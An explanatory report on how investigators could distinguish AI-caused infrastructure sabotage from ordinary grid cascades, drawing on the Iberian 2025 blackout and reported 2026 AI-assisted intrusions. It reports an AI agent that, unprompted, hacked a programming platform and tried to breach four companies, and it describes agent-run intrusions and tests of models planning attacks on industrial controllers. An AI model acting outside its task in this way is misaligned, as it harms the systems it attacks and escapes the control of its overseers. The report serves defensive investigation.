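# Telling AI-caused infrastructure sabotage apart from ordinary cascading failure

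## What exactly would investigators have to tell apart?

A cascading failure is a sequence in which the loss of some components overloads or disconnects others, so that the failure spreads. Electric grids are the best-known case, and a blackout often disrupts other services because water pumps, telephones and traffic signals need electricity. A cascade can begin with an ordinary event, such as a tree touching a power line, or with sabotage, which is deliberate interference meant to damage or disrupt a system. People have usually been the only suspects, but investigators now also have to consider AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or other software. Judging a claim that an AI agent sabotaged a grid takes some knowledge of how the grid behaves without interference.

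### How a grid stays within its limits

Grids store only a small share of the electricity they carry, so generators have to produce it at nearly the moment customers use it. All the generators on a large alternating-current grid turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency, normally 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America and 50 in Europe. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a manual from the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, compares frequency to the water level in a tank that pumps fill and customers drain. The level rises when supply exceeds demand and drops when supply falls short.

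Small mismatches occur all the time and partly correct themselves. Motors draw less power as frequency falls, and most generators have governors, which raise output when frequency is low and reduce it when frequency is high. Large deviations make turbines vibrate and can damage the blades. At very low frequency, automatic equipment disconnects whole blocks of customers to save the rest of the system, which is called load shedding. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the final report of the official inquiry into the North American blackout of 2003, explains these basics in detail.

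Voltage, roughly the pressure that drives current, depends on a separate balance between the supply and use of reactive power, the energy that alternating-current equipment uses to build up electric and magnetic fields. Motors and transformers need reactive power, and heavily loaded lines consume a lot of it. Under heavy load it travels only short distances, so one district can run short while the grid as a whole has plenty. Voltage can collapse uncontrollably if it falls too low, and excessive voltage can cause arcs across insulation.

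Lines also have heating limits. Current warms the metal, the metal expands, and the line sags towards whatever lies below it. Operators cannot simply steer the current elsewhere, because it divides among all available paths in inverse proportion to their impedance, or opposition to alternating current. Suppose two lines feed a city, one with twice the impedance of the other, and each can safely carry 700 megawatts. If the city draws 900, the lines carry 600 and 300, both within their limits. If either line disconnects, the other must carry all 900 megawatts, well over its limit.

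Operators guard against this with the N-1 rule, which requires that the grid be able to lose its most important single component without overloading the others. In the example, they would have to hold the flow to 700 megawatts. After a real loss, the NERC policy in force in 2003 gave them at most 30 minutes to restore that margin. A large cascade therefore usually means that several things went wrong. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force cautioned that several losses in one area are likely to be interdependent and not random, so a run of failures may have no coordinator even if it would be wildly improbable as a coincidence.

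### Relays, controllers and the control room

A protective relay measures conditions on a piece of equipment and signals a circuit breaker to open when it detects a fault. According to *Protective relaying*, a primer from the engineers' professional association IEEE, the purpose is to disconnect as little of the network as possible and keep the rest in service. Some relays act when current passes a threshold. Others calculate the ratio of voltage to current at their location and act when it falls into the range that a fault on the protected line would produce. Heavy current and low voltage can push the ratio into that range even when there is no fault.

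Relays can thus spread a disturbance as well as contain one. The US National Academies' *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017) attributes the near-instant spread of grid disturbances mainly to relays acting unexpectedly in unusual conditions. Relays also disconnect equipment before it burns, so a cascade typically does little serious damage beyond the initial failure. In an ordinary cascade, it is therefore normal for many breakers to open in quick succession over a wide area with hardly any equipment broken.

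The layer above the relays is operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that monitor and run physical equipment. The US standards institute NIST describes its basic unit as the control loop, in which a sensor takes a measurement, a controller compares it with a target, and an actuator such as a valve, motor or breaker makes any needed change. Operators watch and command equipment spread over a wide area through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). A central server passes commands to the equipment and collects telemetry (measurements and status records that the equipment sends automatically), often every few seconds.

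Many field devices can act on their own programming without waiting for the control centre. A breaker may therefore open because a relay beside it detected a fault, because an operator clicked a button, or because a program or an intruder issued the command. The power goes out the same way in each case, but the records differ, because modern relays log which of their elements operated and in what order, with timing to the millisecond.

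### Why water and traffic fail with the power

Infrastructures are interdependent when one needs another in order to work. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Power Resilience Guide for Water and Wastewater Utilities* (2023) describes how power outages affect water systems. Without power for its pumps, a utility may be unable to produce treated water, and firefighting becomes harder. As pressure drops, contaminants can enter the pipes from the surrounding soil. When sewage pumps fail, untreated waste can flow into rivers or back into homes. Telephones and internet links may keep working at first and then fail as batteries and generator fuel run down, so a single power failure can cause new problems hours later.

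Traffic signals fail sooner. All 11,600 in New York City stopped working in the 2003 blackout, according to Baruch College's *Blackout of 2003*. FHWA (2006), the US highway agency, later noted that the city was considering backup power for signals at critical intersections.

A more recent case happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power outage hit about 130,000 homes and businesses. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo's driverless cars stopped when they met dark traffic lights, some in the middle of intersections, and that Waymo suspended its service. An AI system added to the disruption on the streets, but it did not start the outage, and no one has suggested that it aimed to disrupt anything.

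### Sabotage and cascade are not alternatives

The word "cascading" describes how a failure spreads, not how it began. ps-wiki's *Cascading*, an online glossary entry, reproduces the definition that US federal regulators approved in 2016, in which the trigger is "an incident at any location". Fraunhofer's *Cascading Failure* gives the definition used by CIPRNet, a European research project, in which a disruption in one infrastructure makes a component of a second infrastructure fail, and that failure disrupts the second. Under both definitions, the initial event could be sabotage or a lightning strike.

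Investigators have to classify the initiating event, meaning the first fault, error or hostile act in the cascade, and anything that made the spread worse. Asking whether a failure was sabotage or a cascade is a badly formed question, since it may have been both.

In a common-cause failure, several components fail at once because they share a condition, design or setting, without anyone coordinating the failures. One lightning strike, for example, can take out two lines on the same towers. In a cascade, the first line's failure would have overloaded the second, but here the strike disables both directly. Simultaneous failures could therefore come from a common cause, a coordinated attack, or a cascade too fast for coarse records to show which component failed first.

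Deliberately disconnecting customers is not in itself sabotage. DOE's *Need to Consider Intentional Destructive Acts in NEPA Documents* (2006), a US Energy Department notice on environmental reviews, groups sabotage with terrorism, and its title refers to acts that are destructive as well as intentional. Operators who shed load cut people off on purpose, as do Californian utilities that switch off lines in dangerous fire weather, but they have the authority to do so and are trying to prevent something worse.

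### The rival explanations

Seven explanations cover most cases. In the table, "interference" means acting on the system without permission or exceeding the permission given, so it includes an employee who misuses a valid login.

| Explanation | Example | Unauthorised interference? | Aim to disrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment fault or weather | Ice brings down a line | No | No |
| Operator error | Staff misread an overload and respond too late | No | No |
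| Software defect | An alarm program stops without warning | No | No |
| Human attack | An intruder or employee cuts off supply on purpose | Yes | Yes |
| Human attack using AI | A person directs an AI system that does part of the work | Yes | Yes, the person's |
| AI agent's unintended action | An agent doing a legitimate job changes a setting, with effects outside that job | Depends on its permissions | No |
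| Deliberate sabotage by an AI agent | An agent disrupts a system in pursuit of a goal that no person gave it | Yes | Yes, in whatever sense an agent has aims |

Real events seldom have a single cause. The National Academies trace the 2003 blackout to a tree that short-circuited a line, followed by two software errors that left operators unaware of the state of the grid. The blackout therefore combined an equipment fault, a software defect and a failure of human response. NIST lists human error and natural disasters alongside hostile governments and disgruntled employees as sources of threat to operational technology. Investigators have to work out how much each cause contributed, which is harder than choosing one from a list.

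### Three questions

Investigators would have to separate three questions that people tend to confuse in public debate, as they did after the Iberian blackout of 2025. The first is whether anyone, or any AI agent, acted on the system without authority. The second is whether that act caused the outage, or made it larger or longer. The third is who or what did it, and for what purpose.

Interference without an outage is fairly common. The National Academies found in 2017 that attackers were mounting cyber attacks on the US power system, but that none had significantly disrupted service. The intruders who cut power in Ukraine in 2015 had been inside the networks for nine months beforehand. If a storm had blacked out the region in the fifth month, investigators searching those networks would have found intruders who had nothing to do with the outage.

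The cause of an outage can be hard to establish even when no one suspects an attack. Fortune, citing officials, attributed the San Francisco outage to a substation fire. According to Mass Transit's *Holiday S.F. power outage disrupts trains, leaves Waymos stalled on darkened streets* (2025), the outage had started that morning and the fire broke out at about 2:15 p.m. The fire department would say only that the fire was a contributing factor. An afternoon fire could explain why the outage grew, but not why it began in the morning.

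Investigators may find real interference that did not cause the outage, as in this invented example. A winter storm drops a branch on a line outside a city at 18:02. The line's relay opens its breaker, a second line takes on the load, and eleven minutes later that line trips too. The city goes dark, and its pumps and traffic signals stop. Two weeks later, technicians find a malicious file that has been on the utility's SCADA server for five months. But relay records show that both breakers opened on local measurements, in the order expected from the line loads. The server's records contain no command from that hour, and technicians have checked them against the field equipment's records. The interference therefore did not cause the blackout, though it is still worth finding out who planted the file and why.

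In a different version of this case, there is no malicious file. The second line tripped at a load it should have carried because an AI agent that the utility used to tidy up its equipment settings had entered a wrong value in the spring. The storm is still the initiating event, but with the correct value the second line would have held and the city would have kept its power, so the agent's mistake turned a minor fault into a blackout. If the agent had permission to change settings, there was no unauthorised interference, and nothing so far suggests that it intended the harm (though what would count as intent in an AI agent is a difficult question). "AI sabotage" would therefore be the wrong name for this event, even though an AI system caused most of the harm.

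### What depends on the answer

Restoring power comes first and cannot wait for a complete account of the failure. After an ordinary cascade, most equipment is intact and operators can usually trust their instruments while they bring generators and lines back, but after an intrusion they may not be able to. The National Academies warn that automation could then do harm, and that a utility may have to replace compromised relays or return them to the manufacturer. An engineer deciding whether to rely on a screen needs to know whether someone has tampered with it, but identifying who did it can wait. DOE (1993), in a standard on investigating abnormal events, similarly treats the process for investigating suspected sabotage as essentially the usual one, though the priorities may differ.

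Preventing a repeat depends mostly on knowing what caused the outage. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force made 46 recommendations after the 2003 blackout. They included enforceable standards for keeping trees clear of lines, better operator training and better real-time tools, and 13 of them dealt with physical and computer security. A false finding of sabotage would have drawn money and attention to the security recommendations and away from tree clearing. Missing real sabotage leaves the intruder in place. If an AI agent caused the outage by mistake, the remedy is probably narrower permissions and a human check on changes, which investigators would miss if they were hunting for foreign hackers.

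Assigning responsibility requires all three answers. Regulators handle cases where a utility neglected its lines, while a person who attacked them would face a criminal court. If an AI agent was involved, blame might fall on whoever gave it the task, the utility that gave it access or the company that built it, depending on what each asked for and allowed. Even a deliberate act can deserve protection. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force wanted operators who shed load under approved guidelines to be shielded from liability and retaliation. The standard of proof should also rise with the consequences of being wrong. A utility that isolates a server on suspicion risks a few hours' inconvenience, whereas a government that wrongly accuses another state of blacking out a city makes a much more serious mistake.

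## Has an AI agent ever interfered with power, water or traffic systems?

None of the official warnings and press accounts described below reports an AI agent cutting off electricity or water, or disabling traffic signals. In 2026, however, AI agents broke into government computer networks, and people used AI-written programs to reach industrial controllers. The closest traffic case is the San Francisco outage of December 2025, when driverless cars stopped in the streets after the power failed.

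News coverage uses "AI attack" for cases in which AI did very different amounts of the work. A person may have an AI system write a tool and then use it without AI help, a person may choose a target and leave much of the intrusion to an agent, or an agent may attack something that nobody told it to attack. Investigators need to know which case they have, because in the first the AI's work may have ended weeks before the outage, while in the other two an agent was active during the intrusion.

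| Events in 2026 | AI's part | Reported physical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts aimed at US industrial controllers | Helped people write the tools | None |
| Attacks on US water utilities | None shown | Pressure changes, precautionary boil-water notices |
| Intrusion into Taiwanese government systems | Agents did much of the work for human operators | None |
| US incidents involving AI attack frameworks | Agents automated stages of the intrusions | None |
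| OpenAI agent's hack of a programming platform | Agent acted without being told to attack | None |

### AI-written tools for industrial controllers

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small, rugged computer that runs physical equipment, for example by starting a pump when a tank runs low. On 19 August 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency issued advisory AA26-231A, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). They warned that unidentified attackers were using AI to write scripts (short programs) aimed at S7 controllers, a common family of PLCs, in the United States.

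According to the agencies, the attackers were reading data from controllers and writing data to them. Writing to a controller without permission is interference even if the pumps keep running, so by this account people have already interfered with industrial equipment using tools that AI helped to write. But the AI had no part in the attack after the script was written. A controller responds to a script's command in the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote the script, and its records would look the same.

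NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA judged that the activity was probably reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. They said it could lead to stopped processes, damaged equipment and cascading effects, but reported no outage. They named no culprit, and their technical section does not explain how they established that AI wrote the scripts. They may have good reasons for keeping their method private, but without it a utility's own investigators cannot run the same check on a script they find.

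The agencies did suggest signs to look for, including controller changes with no matching work order and connections that appear to be scripted rather than made by a person. Both signs help show whether anyone acted without authority. They are much less useful for identifying AI, because utilities' own software routinely connects to equipment automatically and hackers were writing scripts long before language models existed.

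AI may have widened the range of people who could carry out such an attack. In *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026), Brian Proctor, who heads the industrial security company Frenos, said that people who could not previously have written an attack script can now get a working one sooner after a flaw is published. Industrial systems used to be protected partly by how few people understood them. John Hultquist, an analyst at Google, expects less capable groups to gain abilities that only leading states once had, according to the Chinese trade press article *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (CBINEWS, 2026). If that is right, an attack that shows specialist knowledge of a water plant no longer points as strongly to a state or a former employee.

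### The attacks on American water utilities

Shortly before the advisory, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states reported intrusions aimed at their PLCs. Greig described the intruders as allegedly Iranian. The attacks had small physical effects. Sabin (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* that the hackers altered water pressure in some towns and that officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution.

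The main evidence for AI involvement is the type of equipment targeted. Sabin noted that the AI-written scripts in the federal advisory target a type of device that had played a key role in the water attacks. The agencies also listed water among the sectors the scripts' users were targeting most. The two campaigns took place in roughly the same month too, so there is good reason to look for a connection. But the device is common across American industry, and two unrelated groups could easily have chosen it. The agencies did not attribute the script activity to anyone, and they did not report finding such a script at any of the attacked utilities.

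CBINEWS said there was no evidence of AI in the water attacks. Most of the victims were small community systems whose controllers were poorly protected and reachable from the internet, and Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, said the attackers had used flaws known for years. This shows that the attackers didn't need AI, but they may still have used it. The article also appeared on 17 August, two days before the advisory. On the published evidence, the water attacks were human sabotage, and any role for AI is unproven.

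The same goes for a British case that came closer to a loss of power. Sabin cited a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a British power plant, prompting a four-day shutdown that did not affect the country's wider supply. An executive at the security company Nozomi Networks had "medium confidence" that the same group was behind the British and American attacks. Sabin does not say what kind of plant it was, which devices the hackers reached, or whether they stopped the plant themselves or its operators shut it down as a precaution. An investigator would need to know who stopped the plant before calling the shutdown an effect of sabotage.

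### Intrusions that agents carried out for people

The best-documented agent intrusion of the year took place in Taiwan in July. Reuters's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that investigators recovered what the Israeli security company Dream called the agents' "complete operational workspace". The archive held about 1,400 files the agents had produced as they worked. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) summarises Dream's findings. The operators built their system from two open-source agent platforms. Over about four days it launched 12 waves of attacks, with up to eight agents working in parallel on different targets or techniques. It mapped 21 connected government systems, took over 85 employee accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records.

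Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs found in its own investigation that overseas hackers had combined manual work with AI agents, including OpenClaw, a general-purpose open-source agent. This confirmation matters because Dream sells security to governments and declined to share its data with Reuters. AI involvement is therefore well established, though many of the details still come from Dream alone.

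The files also show why investigators should check an agent's records against those of the systems it attacked. SecureWorld reports that Dream found the agents had discarded seven of their own findings as false, including a supposed database flaw that was actually an email server responding too slowly. An agent can mistakenly record something that did not happen, so if a recovered log included an entry for opening a breaker, investigators would still need the breaker's own records to confirm it.

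Calling the attack "fully autonomous" overstates the AI's role. The ministry described a hybrid operation, and Cris Thomas, a researcher at the security company Semgrep, told Blanchard and Satter that a capable human operator must have chosen the target and set the objective. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, noted a similar dispute over an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic had disclosed the previous autumn, in which people turned out to have done significant work. Under the explanations set out earlier, the Taiwan case counts as a human attack using AI, even if agents made most of the hour-to-hour decisions.

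Press accounts disagree about what happened to the energy companies. CyberScoop quoted Dream's report as saying that the system extended its work to a nuclear safety agency and "7+ energy sector companies", and scanned them for weaknesses. SecureWorld also describes scanning. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, says the attackers expanded their operations to at least seven energy companies. Lagonsin's *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (2026) says the operation "moved into" them, and CBINEWS reported that the attackers had compromised them.

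Of these accounts, Dream's own statement is closest to the evidence, and it supports only the first version. Scanning a company's systems means checking them for possible ways in, and it does not mean that anyone got in. Even a successful break-in would probably have begun in office computers rather than in the equipment that controls electricity, and none of these accounts describes an agent reaching that equipment. An investigator should therefore not repeat the claim that "AI agents breached seven energy companies" without better evidence.

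Agent-run intrusions then became common. At the start of December, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" US incidents involving attack frameworks in which AI agents automate stages of an intrusion (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. Some of these frameworks need little from a person beyond the initial goal. Canadian officials described incidents in which attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing the target.

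It is unclear how many of these cases involved a utility. "Critical infrastructure" in US usage includes hospitals and banks as well as power and water, and Greig gives no breakdown by sector and mentions no physical effects. CISA also said that the frameworks let hackers work faster and against more targets but don't change their tactics. An agent's break-in will therefore probably leave much the same traces as an ordinary one.

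OpenAI disclosed in July that one of its agents, acting unprompted, had hacked a platform for programmers and tried to breach four other companies, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Agent Attack Hit Other Companies* (2026). Anthropic has also disclosed unintended actions by its models. OpenAI called the four other targets publicly available services, and the newspaper reported no effect on power, water or traffic.

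### What models can do in tests

The most detailed figures on whether AI agents could cause an outage come from Frenos, Proctor's company, which tested 10 AI models on planning attacks against industrial systems such as the software that monitors water treatment. Sabin (2026) reported the results in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*. Researchers gave each model an objective and information about possible targets, and the model had to work out the steps to reach the objective. A model succeeded if it produced a complete plan; it did not have to carry out the plan.

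Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts at complete plans. Three of the ten models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three others that the researchers counted among the most advanced succeeded between 17.9% and 31.9% of the time. Among models whose weights anyone can download, the best foreign one scored 36.2% and the best American one 5.2%.

If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made 252, too many for luck alone to plausibly explain a gap between 90% and 30%. The cause of the gap is unclear. Frenos did not name the models, and Sabin does not report whether the low scorers tried and failed or refused to help, so low scores may not reflect low ability. Frenos also sells industrial security, so it has an interest in alarming results.

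Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reported tests in which Anthropic's Claude could help hackers develop strategies against the kind of PLCs that water utilities use. According to CBINEWS, researchers at the University of Toronto used an openly available model from 2025 to build a self-spreading program that found weaknesses by itself and moved through a test network. The network imitated a company's office computers and contained no industrial equipment.

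These results cannot be combined to show a trend, because the tests used different tasks and definitions of success. AI is very likely "getting better" at this kind of hacking, in the words of Sabin's headline, given how fast models have improved at computer work generally. But the Frenos scores come from a single round of testing, so they cannot show change over time. Measuring a trend would require giving the same tasks to successive models.

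A 90% score does not mean that nine in ten real attacks would work, because the models in the Frenos test started with information that a real attacker would first have to collect. A plan can also fail because a drawing is out of date, a valve is under manual control, or a protective relay disconnects the equipment first. The test also didn't include operators, who notice problems and intervene.

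The scores could also understate the danger. Frenos used a fairly simple setup to guide the models, and its co-founder Harry Thomas said a more capable one could have raised the results. Sabin adds that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack might disrupt them. This matters more to an outage investigator, because an agent that would fail a test by never reaching its objective could still stop a pump by accident at a working utility. Low scores are therefore weak grounds for ruling out AI as the cause of an outage.

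### How seriously to take the AI explanation at the outset

Before looking at the evidence, an investigator should consider the base rate, meaning how common a cause is among all comparable events. Equipment faults, bad weather and human error often cause outages. Human attackers cause them far less often, although they cut power in Ukraine in 2015 and struck Polish energy sites in December 2025. The published reports described here include no outage caused by an AI agent. If a city loses power and nothing else is known, an AI agent is therefore one of the least likely causes.

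AI involvement still belongs on the list of possible causes. If investigators had checked 300 outages for it and found none, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of cases. None of these reports gives the number of outages checked for AI involvement, so even that rough limit can't be calculated from them. Disclosure is also slow. The Taiwanese intrusion happened in early July and became public in mid-August, so a case from November 2026 might not be public yet.

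The estimate should change a great deal if technicians find an intrusion. AI agents were taking part in many intrusions by late 2026, so it would be reasonable to suspect that one took part here too. But the intrusion may have had nothing to do with the outage, as with the malicious file in the earlier winter-storm example.

The explanations involving AI are not equally plausible. A human attack using AI is the most plausible, since people have repeatedly carried out such attacks, though none is known to have caused an outage. The likelihood of an unintended action by an agent depends heavily on whether any agent had access to the utility's systems. The utility and its contractors can often determine this on the first day, and if no agent had access, this explanation becomes much less likely. Deliberate sabotage by an agent pursuing its own goal has the least support and should require the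 most evidence.

Investigators can do all of this without delaying the ordinary inquiry into weather, equipment and relay settings. They should save computer records from the first hours because those records may not last and can help test every explanation on the list.

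## How does an ordinary blackout spread, and why can it look deliberate?

On 28 April 2025, a mild and sunny day, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in less than 90 seconds. The outage affected more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. It is now one of the best-documented cascades, and it had several features that people associate with an attack.

ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout. Their 472-page final report, published in March 2026, is the main account of what happened. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), experts from Austrian and Hungarian grid operators, which the blackout had not affected, led the panel. The panel also included someone from Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, whose conduct it was examining.

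### From a normal morning to collapse

Spain had plenty of electricity that day. At 12:30, according to the German think tank Agora Energiewende, the Spanish mainland was generating 32.4 gigawatts, about 70% of it from wind and sun, against a demand of 25.2 gigawatts. Much of the surplus went abroad or was used to pump water uphill for storage. Voltage on the main 400-kilovolt network had been less steady since about 9:00, and shortly after 10:30 it briefly came close to Spain's upper limit of 435 kilovolts in one part of the country.

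Two oscillations followed, in which power, voltage and frequency swung rhythmically. The first ran from 12:03 to 12:08 and repeated about every 1.6 seconds. The panel traced it to unstable power converters in one area of southern Spain. Converters are the electronics that connect equipment such as solar plants to the grid. The second oscillation ran from 12:19 to 12:22 and repeated about every five seconds. It was a familiar kind in which distant parts of the European grid swing against each other.

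Operators in Spain and France calmed both oscillations by reducing Spanish exports, connecting extra lines and changing how the direct-current link between the two countries operated. These steps also raised the voltage. At the low points of the oscillations, operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that lower voltage by absorbing reactive power. They had to reconnect these manually, and by 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in service. The voltage was below 420 kilovolts then, and the oscillations had died away.

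| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW. Smaller wind and solar units lose 208 MW. Net demand on local networks rises by about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer in the Granada area disconnects, and 355 MW of generation goes with it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in the Badajoz area disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
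| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding begins |
| 12:33:20 to 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to Morocco and then to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the whole system collapses |

The three large losses listed in the panel's own summary, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), total 2,010 megawatts, about 6% of what mainland Spain was generating at 12:30. Some accounts give 2.5 gigawatts because they add the 208 and 317 megawatts from the minute before. The 317 is uncertain because a meter on the local network registers the same change when rooftop solar panels switch off as when customers use more power.

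By 12:33:19 the cascade could no longer be stopped. The lines between regions act like springs that keep a grid's generators in step. When a region loses generation, its remaining generators slow down and power flows in from its neighbours. If those generators fall too far behind, the lines can't pull them back into step, and relays cut the connection to protect the equipment. Load shedding, which disconnects customers when frequency drops, ran as designed on both sides of the border. But the problem here was high voltage, which disconnecting customers does not fix and can make worse.

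### Why each loss pushed the voltage higher

Most textbook cascades spread through overloaded lines, but the Iberian cascade spread through reactive power, whose balance sets the voltage. Spain had a surplus, which raises voltage.

High-voltage lines are part of the reason. A line supplies reactive power whenever it is switched on, but it also consumes some, in proportion to the square of the current. A line that supplies 100 units and consumes 160 at full current takes a net 60 from the grid. At half the current it consumes only 40, so it adds a net 60. A lightly loaded line therefore raises the voltage, which is why cutting exports and switching in extra lines had the side effect of pushing the voltage up.

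Power plants were absorbing much of the surplus reactive power, but most Spanish wind and solar plants did so at a fixed power factor, so the amount stayed in a constant ratio to their output regardless of the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that at a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for each unit of ordinary power. When large plants cut output by 500 megawatts in the minute after 12:32, they therefore also stopped absorbing about 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power). The rules required these plants to run this way, so this could happen without anyone making a mistake.

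The Granada transformer then disconnected while absorbing 165 megavars, so the grid lost more absorption at once than it had through that whole minute of reductions. Voltage rose at neighbouring plants, where some relays were already close to their disconnection thresholds. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power and left the lines more lightly loaded, which brought the next plant closer to its threshold. Albustami and Taha describe this as a contest between two feedback loops: voltage control pushes the voltage back down, while relay trips (automatic disconnections) push it up. Switching a reactor by hand was too slow, and the panel concluded that only automatic equipment could have acted in the last 38 seconds.

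The Granada transformer disconnected because of overvoltage while the 400-kilovolt network beside it was at 417.9 kilovolts, well inside the Spanish limit. *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, published by Modern Power Systems, reports that the protection that operated was on the transformer's 220-kilovolt side. An investigator who didn't know this might suspect that someone had altered the relay's settings, because it would seem to have acted at a permitted voltage.

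Suppose the transformer's ratio turns 400 kilovolts into 232. It would then turn 417.9 into just over 242, and a relay set to act at 10% above 220 kilovolts would disconnect the plant while the main network looked healthy. Transformers can adjust their ratios, but they typically wait 30 to 120 seconds before each step, so the ratio stays fixed for the few seconds that matter.

At the next trip, near Badajoz, the recorded voltage was 435.4 kilovolts, just above the limit. According to Modern Power Systems, the panel cautioned that this figure might already include the effect of the plants disconnecting, because the instruments calculate each value over a short window. The panel's October 2025 slides, ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), give the last control-room readings before the trip as 429.9 to 434.0 kilovolts, depending on the measuring point. The voltage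 was therefore already high when the plants disconnected, which fits the cascade explanation but does not prove that overvoltage protection disconnected them. The panel's first report listed the reason for these trips as unknown.

### Why the panel named no single cause

ENTSO-E states the conclusion as "Not a single root cause, but a combination of several key factors". This is a specific finding about how little margin the Spanish grid had left, and each part of it can be checked, though a suspicious reader could take it for evasion.

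Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to run at up to 435 kilovolts, while the usual European ceiling is 420. Plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they entered service, so at best five kilovolts separated a permitted voltage from a mass disconnection. Power Magazine reports that some plants had set their protection to trip below even those levels, or to trip without waiting for a brief spike to pass.

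Conventional power stations were supposed to help hold the voltage down. Several supplied the required reactive power less than 75% of the time that morning, under a procedure from 2000 that set no clear response time. The panel reported this shortfall but did not conclude that anyone had broken the rules. Operators also could not see or control most rooftop solar systems, which were disconnecting as the voltage rose.

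The panel also found in simulations that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Additional heavy rotating generators, which many commentators had called for, would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe once the trips began, because plants disconnected too quickly.

These findings weaken the case for sabotage, since most of the weaknesses were in rules, settings and habits that predated the blackout by months or years. They explain how a modest disturbance became a collapse without anyone directing it. They cannot by themselves show that the first disturbance was accidental, because a grid this close to its limits would have responded the same way to a deliberate one. Ruling out sabotage also takes a separate search of computer systems, which Spanish investigators carried out.

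WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not establish why some generators disconnected before the blackout, because their owners said they had no fault recordings. These generators tripped as the voltage was rising, alongside others that overvoltage relays are known to have disconnected. The best guess is that the cause was the same, and an investigator should record it as a guess.

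The parties interpreted the report to suit their interests. Red Eléctrica (2026) announced that it "did not fail" ("no falló") and pointed to generators that had disconnected improperly or controlled voltage badly. pv magazine, a solar industry publication, says the report attributes responsibility to Red Eléctrica, conventional and renewable plants, and the regulations. The panel declined to assign liability. Such disputes are normal after a large blackout, so a company's eagerness to blame others is poor evidence that it is concealing an attack.

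### Distant sites that fail together

In the third Iberian loss, plants in provinces from Segovia, north of Madrid, to Huelva, on the Atlantic coast, disconnected within about one second. Someone unfamiliar with grids might well conclude that the plants had all received the same command.

The relays were all reacting to the voltage. A change in voltage spreads through a connected network almost instantly, so relays with similar thresholds respond at about the same time without any link to one another. Their responses may also be less simultaneous than they look. The panel said that the exact sequence was hard to determine because not all the data was accurately synchronised. If one plant's clock is half a second off, two events a quarter of a second apart can appear in the wrong order.

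If high voltage was driving the trips, they should begin where voltage was highest and spread outwards, which gives a rough test. The first two losses were in southern and south-western Spain, and no generator in Portugal disconnected before 12:33:18. An order sent to many sites could produce any pattern, including this one, but the cascade explanation would have been weaker if the first plants to disconnect had been in places with low voltage.

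An event in Virginia on 10 July 2024 isolates the effect of shared settings. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line at about 7 p.m. Breakers disconnected the line and then, as is standard practice, tried reclosing it in case the fault had cleared. The fault was still there, and three attempts at each end of the line led to six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each short circuit ended within 66 milliseconds, as it should have, but the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, all of it from data centres. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* says 60 data centres were involved, though NERC gives no count.

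No utility equipment had disconnected the data centres. From the control room, it would have looked as if dozens of customers had decided together to disconnect. NERC's investigators compared the times of the voltage dips with the fall in demand and found that demand had dropped by about 1,260 megawatts at the third dip. They then asked the data centres' owners what their equipment was programmed to do. Many sites had a control scheme that counts disturbances and, typically after three within a minute, moves the whole site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, well within that limit.

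This was a common-cause failure, in which sites with the same rule experienced the same dips. The explanation is convincing because it accounts for details that a remote command would not. Someone switching off data centres remotely would have no reason to wait for the third dip. If the explanation is right, sites with ordinary battery backup and no counting scheme should have reconnected almost at once, while those with the scheme should have stayed disconnected for hours. Most of the lost demand did take hours to return.

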